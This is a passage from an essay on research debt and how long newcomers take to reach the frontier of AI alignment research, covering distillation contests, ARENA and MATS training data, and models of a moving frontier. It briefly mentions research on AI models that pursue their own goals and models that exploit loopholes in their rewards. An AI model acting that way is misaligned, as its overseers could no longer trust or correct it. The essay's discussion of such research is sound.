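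Experiments give some support to the worry about delegation. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than the control group in practice, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports a similar finding by Shen and Tamkin among professional software engineers learning a new programming library. The engineers with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz and weren't significantly faster. Neither trial measured research taste, which takes years to develop.

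Feng and Liu propose introducing AI in stages. A student would have to write one or two literature surveys alone, to a supervisor's standard, before using agents for the next. Before using agents for coding, the student would have to build a standard method from scratch and explain how it fails. Each requirement applies only once, so it doesn't slow the student down after that.

Nobody has tested this scheme over a whole PhD. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested a much shorter version, in which people wrote from a set of documents and had a language model either from the start or only later. When they got the model made little difference to comprehension. Given enough time, people who started without it went back to the documents far more as they wrote. When time was short, 38% of those who got the model late couldn't use it effectively,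 so a supervisor using the scheme would probably have to allow students more time at the beginning.

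## How the idea is used in debates about entering AI alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people actually want. Many of them expect very powerful AI within years and think too few researchers are working on the problem, so they want newcomers to become productive quickly.

Alignment is a good place to look for uses of time to the frontier as a measure of research debt. People in the field cite *Research Debt*, but mostly to ask for better explanations.

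### From "Research Debt" to a call for distillers

Much of the discussion happens on LessWrong, whose topic page on distillation reproduces the essay's four kinds of debt. The page adds that newcomers should be able to learn new ideas easily so that they can discover more. It addresses how hard it is to reach the research frontier, but not how long it takes.

In 2022, a user called Lizka posted excerpts from the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, with notes on how research becomes useful. Research on preventing the spread of disease, for instance, may achieve nothing unless policymakers understand it. Policymakers don't need to reach the research frontier, so the notes don't cover how long it takes to get there.

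In April 2022, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers*. He thought that many technical alignment researchers were "bad-to-mediocre" at writing up their ideas, and that even the better ones lost a lot of time to it. One of his own posts took so long to explain that it came out about two months after he had the rough math, and he still didn't think the explanation was very good.

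Wentworth described two kinds of distiller. An independent distiller would explain why other people's published research matters, invent new examples and work out the intuition behind the math. His example was Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment, though for a broader audience than Wentworth had in mind. An adjunct distiller would work alongside one researcher or a small team and regularly write up what they were thinking. Mark Xu had done this with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano, two established alignment researchers, and Wentworth believed that Xu aimed to do technical research later.

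If a funder paid adjuncts to explain research carefully, the researchers themselves would lose much less. Adjuncts could also publish the better versions of ideas that experts share only in conversation. But the total work might well go up, because an adjunct has to understand an idea before explaining it, and its author already does. The explanation would then need more readers to be worth the effort.

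The delay in publishing results bothered Wentworth, but he didn't discuss how long newcomers take to reach the frontier or mention research debt. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his post linked to Olah and Carter's essay.

A later post on the same forum comes closest to using this measure. Its author argued that distillation would save newcomers some of the time they spend on confusing explanations and make them ready to do research much earlier. But like Olah and Carter, the author didn't use the time newcomers take to estimate how much research debt alignment has.

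### A contest, a course and a write-a-thon

In 2022, an organizer at UC Berkeley's effective altruism group ran a student contest inspired by Wentworth's post. The contest received 48 entries from 26 universities. Two judges from a panel of five people working in alignment scored each entry, and an explanation of one of Wentworth's research programs won first prize.

The organizer mostly reported on recruitment. Several entrants had never come across the group, and the winner seemed about the right level for a selective training program in alignment research. The organizer, who hadn't studied computer science, also found the entries helpful. The judges already knew the field, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the explanations would work for newcomers.

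*Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* describes a six-week course, starting that September, for people who already knew the basics of AI safety. Participants worked in groups of three or four with a facilitator. They spent two weeks on what makes a distillation helpful and how to write one, one week understanding their source, and two weeks writing. In the last week, they reviewed whether their ideas about distillation had held up. The organizers wanted an open discussion because they weren't sure what makes a distillation great.

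In June 2023 AISafety.info, a question-and-answer website that Rob Miles started, announced a three-day "write-a-thon" with prizes of up to $1,000. The organizers also planned to use it to choose at least five people for a fellowship that paid $2,500 a month for full-time distillation. The fellowship went some way toward the reliable jobs in distillation that Olah and Carter had wanted, though it lasted only three months.

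According to AISafety.info, a second event that August didn't require much technical knowledge because some of the questions were for readers who had never heard of AI safety. Answers to these questions help beginners, whereas Wentworth had wanted explanations of other researchers' math, which is much closer to the research frontier. A member of the site's team put its traffic in 2023 at about 20,000 visitors a month, but that figure doesn't measure how much anyone learned.

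### Whether enough people know how to explain

Issa Rice doubted the calls and contests from the start. In a May 2022 LessWrong post, *How to get people to produce more great exposition?*, Rice argued that they rested on wrong assumptions about the skill of explaining. Rice thought that almost nobody can reliably produce good explanations, that doing so depends heavily on taste, and that people struggle to learn it alone. If so, encouragement and money will mostly produce mediocre explanations. Mentors could teach the skill, but only to a few people at a time.

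Rice wanted people to study explanation as a science, by finding out what makes a good explanation work and turning it into techniques others can learn. Rice compared explanations with mathematical proofs. Bright high-school students write terrible proofs, but a university course or a few textbooks reliably fix this. Nothing similar exists for explanations yet.

Wentworth replied that he broadly agreed. He thought his post had been worth writing because it took little effort, but he didn't think it had addressed the main bottleneck. He was a bit more hopeful about money, because funders should find great explainers unusually easy to identify. Their work is public, and people with less expertise can understand it. The main risk is that readers can feel they have understood something when they haven't. He suggested checking their understanding by having them use what they had learned, which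 would also have been a good way to judge the contest.

Later comments support Rice. One commenter wrote that most distillations on the forum, including many of their own, had been a useful exercise for the writer but useless to most other people. Another, looking back at the wave of projects, found many of the results "kinda meh" and had started to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title. This commenter pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, while a contest mainly produces distillations.

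Asking beginners for explanations can add to the noise in a field, and *Research Debt* counts noise as debt. Writing the explanations may still shorten the beginners' own time to the frontier, even if it does little for anyone else's. One researcher who had spent their first few months in alignment writing unoriginal explanations called it a great way to learn.

### How long newcomers take

*PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) describes how Daniel Ziegler left a machine learning PhD at Stanford, spent six weeks preparing for an interview and got a job on OpenAI's safety team. The PhD might have taken six years. To prepare, he read one or two papers a day from a list of 50 on deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. He reimplemented a handful of them, sometimes coding for 12 hours a day.

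Ziegler already had a computer science degree from MIT and had started the PhD, so the gap between six weeks and six years overstates how much time is avoidable. His job was to build and test prototypes of other researchers' ideas, which is what he had practiced. Someone can be very useful in this kind of job before knowing enough to add something new to the field. Getting hired after six weeks therefore shows how quickly a well-prepared person can become employable, which may be well before they reach the frontier.

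Training programs now provide better numbers. ARENA, a course in London on machine learning skills for AI safety, had 29 participants in January and February 2026. On average, they estimated that the material in the four-week course would have taken them 9.4 weeks to learn alone. They estimated 3.2 weeks for the week on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and 3.0 weeks for the week on reinforcement learning. ARENA reports that the next course, in May and June, had 26 participants, who gave a similar overall estimate of 9.6 weeks.

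These figures look like a lower bound on the avoidable time, but they are guesses by people who never learned the material alone. Some of the difference also has little to do with explanation. One participant in the later course said its main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, more than speed.

The estimates also depend on who is learning. The optional first week covered the basics of neural networks for both groups. The earlier group estimated that learning the same topics alone would have taken them 1.6 weeks, while the later group estimated 2.6 weeks. The later group had rated their own knowledge lower at the start, and fewer of them were software engineers.

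Measuring from the first day of a course leaves out most of the time people spend preparing for research. The later ARENA course, which lasted five weeks, had 571 applicants. Of the 26 people who finished, twelve had or were working towards PhDs, and eight had arrived with experience in AI safety. Six had full-time jobs in the field lined up at the end, but all six had received their offers before the course began.

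MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, takes participants closer to the frontier. Its summer 2026 program was 12 weeks long, and about three quarters of its fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months, so many of them train for roughly 9 to 15 months. The autumn program is 10 weeks long, according to MATS. Part-time programs take more calendar time. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* describes a 14-week program for people who can't pause their jobs or studies.

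Most of the published outcomes concern jobs. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. The number who had found something new would be more useful for measuring time to the frontier. An earlier MATS report gives both kinds of figure for fellows who stayed on after the spring 2024 program. Of these fellows, 75% had published results in some form, such as a paper, forum post or code, and 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months.

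A fellow who publishes something new within a year has probably reached some part of the frontier, but may have needed a mentor to point out a good problem and explain the background. Unless someone writes that explanation down, next year's fellows will need a mentor too. So a field can have a lot of research debt and still train people quickly if it has enough mentors. MATS reports 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors so far.

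It is also unclear how long the same people would have taken without the programs. In an older survey of the program's alumni, 24% said it had brought a publication forward by at least a month, and 78% said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without it. But an evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programs in 2026 found that none had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. All 17 programs turn away most of their applicants, so they could follow up those who narrowly missed out.

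### What a short time could mean

If able newcomers can reach the frontier of alignment research in about a year, it seems more likely that the field is young and has less accumulated knowledge to learn than that its research debt is low. People in the field complain a lot about its explanations, which would be surprising if research debt were low.

Urgency can also make training shorter, even if the field's explanations are very poor. In Jones's model, education takes a fixed share of lifetime earnings, so someone who expects ten useful years before AI transforms their field will study for less time, and learn a narrower topic, than someone who expects forty. Many alignment researchers presumably care more about reducing risk than about income, but the reasoning is similar.

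### Several frontiers, all moving

Alignment has several research frontiers, so the time it takes to reach one depends on the topic. In the 2018 interview reported by Wiblin and Harris, Catherine Olsson, then at Google Brain, said that AI safety was "definitely not one field". Some people were training systems on human feedback, others were proving theorems about decision theory, and her own group studied how to make models robust to inputs meant to fool them. Ziegler's six weeks prepared him well for work on human feedback but hardly at all for decision theory.

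An average across all topics would depend on which ones newcomers choose. Suppose half pick a topic that takes two years to learn and half pick one that takes six months, for an average of 15 months. If fashions change and 90% pick the shorter topic, the average falls to about eight months, even though neither topic is explained any better.

The frontiers also move quickly. In a 2025 exchange on LessWrong, one person suggested that newcomers should mostly ignore new papers and read textbooks and overviews until they reach the cutting edge. This person added that alignment seemed to have too little work unifying older research. Another replied that the field's questions change slowly but its subject matter changes fast because AI systems keep improving, and compared this to doing biology in a place where evolution runs a thousand times faster. Some findings go stale, and it's hard to predict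 which ones. The second person did name some attempts to organize the field, including the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook.

The complaint surprised a third person, who had expected distillation to be more neglected in physics than in alignment, and who asked what was missing. The answer was that the field lacked a detailed account of which kinds of models find loopholes in the way they are rewarded, and when. The person who had complained doubted that anyone could unify all the approaches to alignment, but thought that comparing them in pairs might be useful.

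A little algebra shows what a moving frontier does to the measure. Suppose a newcomer starts with K weeks of material to learn, and every week the field adds new material that takes v weeks to learn. The time to the frontier, T, is then

T = K + vT, so T = K/(1 − v)

where v is less than 1. With K = 40, a newcomer needs 40 weeks if the field stands still and 80 if v = 0.5. Both fields could be equally well explained, so the extra 40 weeks wouldn't show any extra debt. But if better explanations halved the work of learning everything, old and new, the times would fall to 20 weeks and about 27. The faster field gains more from better explanations, because its newcomers have less time to fall behind.

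When findings become obsolete, newcomers have less to learn. If a quarter of the original 40 weeks of material became obsolete, someone starting afterwards would have only 30 weeks of it to learn. Anyone who had already learned the obsolete quarter would have lost ten weeks, however clear the explanations were.

### Researchers who don't build on each other

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, has argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times the size could finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, each skilled newcomer with their own vision pursues a new direction and doesn't speed up the others much. He gave a deliberately crude model in which every vision succeeds after 30 years of work. In that model, adding more visionaries can't produce a solution sooner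 than 30 years after the first visionary started.

Time to the frontier fails as a measure of research debt when people start entirely new lines of research. Each of them is at the frontier of their own line almost immediately, because nobody has worked on it before. A field full of such people would have very short times to the frontier, even if none of them could follow the others' work.

Olah and Carter would probably suspect research debt in such a fragmented field, but Soares explained the fragmentation differently. He thought there were very many possible approaches, and that people with different intuitions would naturally explore different ones. He considered this healthy and normal in the history of science, but worrying if time is short. A commenter partly blamed LessWrong's culture, saying that people there prefer to reinvent ideas, whereas academic publishing forces researchers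 to build on earlier work. Better explanations might help, though perhaps not if people simply enjoy reinventing ideas more.

Another commenter questioned the 30-year model. If each line of research has the same chance of success every year and would take 30 years on average, the first of n independent lines succeeds after 30/n years on average. Five lines would then take six years, the same as if everyone had worked together. This depends on some lines getting lucky early. If every line needs at least 20 years, no number of them will produce a solution in ten.

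Another reply was that researchers help later arrivals even when they work on different things. A latecomer can read what earlier researchers tried, understand the problem in outline and choose a more direct approach. This seems right, but it works only if the earlier researchers explained what they tried. Otherwise the latecomer may spend a year on an idea that someone has already abandoned.

### One text, two readers

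*Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, is about the possibility that training produces a model that pursues its own goals. One LessWrong commenter considered it a distillation because it clarified ways of thinking that many alignment researchers already used, and thought it was one of the most valuable in the field. Someone new to alignment replied that it had been "particularly thick" on first reading, when every sentence had felt heavy, but was much easier months later.

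The text was the same both times. It supplied much of the missing interpretive labor for researchers who had only discussed these ideas informally. The newcomer still had plenty of work to do, and some of that may have been necessary time, since no text can include all the background it requires. Olah and Carter's formula uses the same b, the time needed to understand somebody else's work, for every reader. Here b differed between readers, and it fell for the newcomer within a few months. The newcomer had apparently also written a distillation of the first part, and explaining it may have helped.
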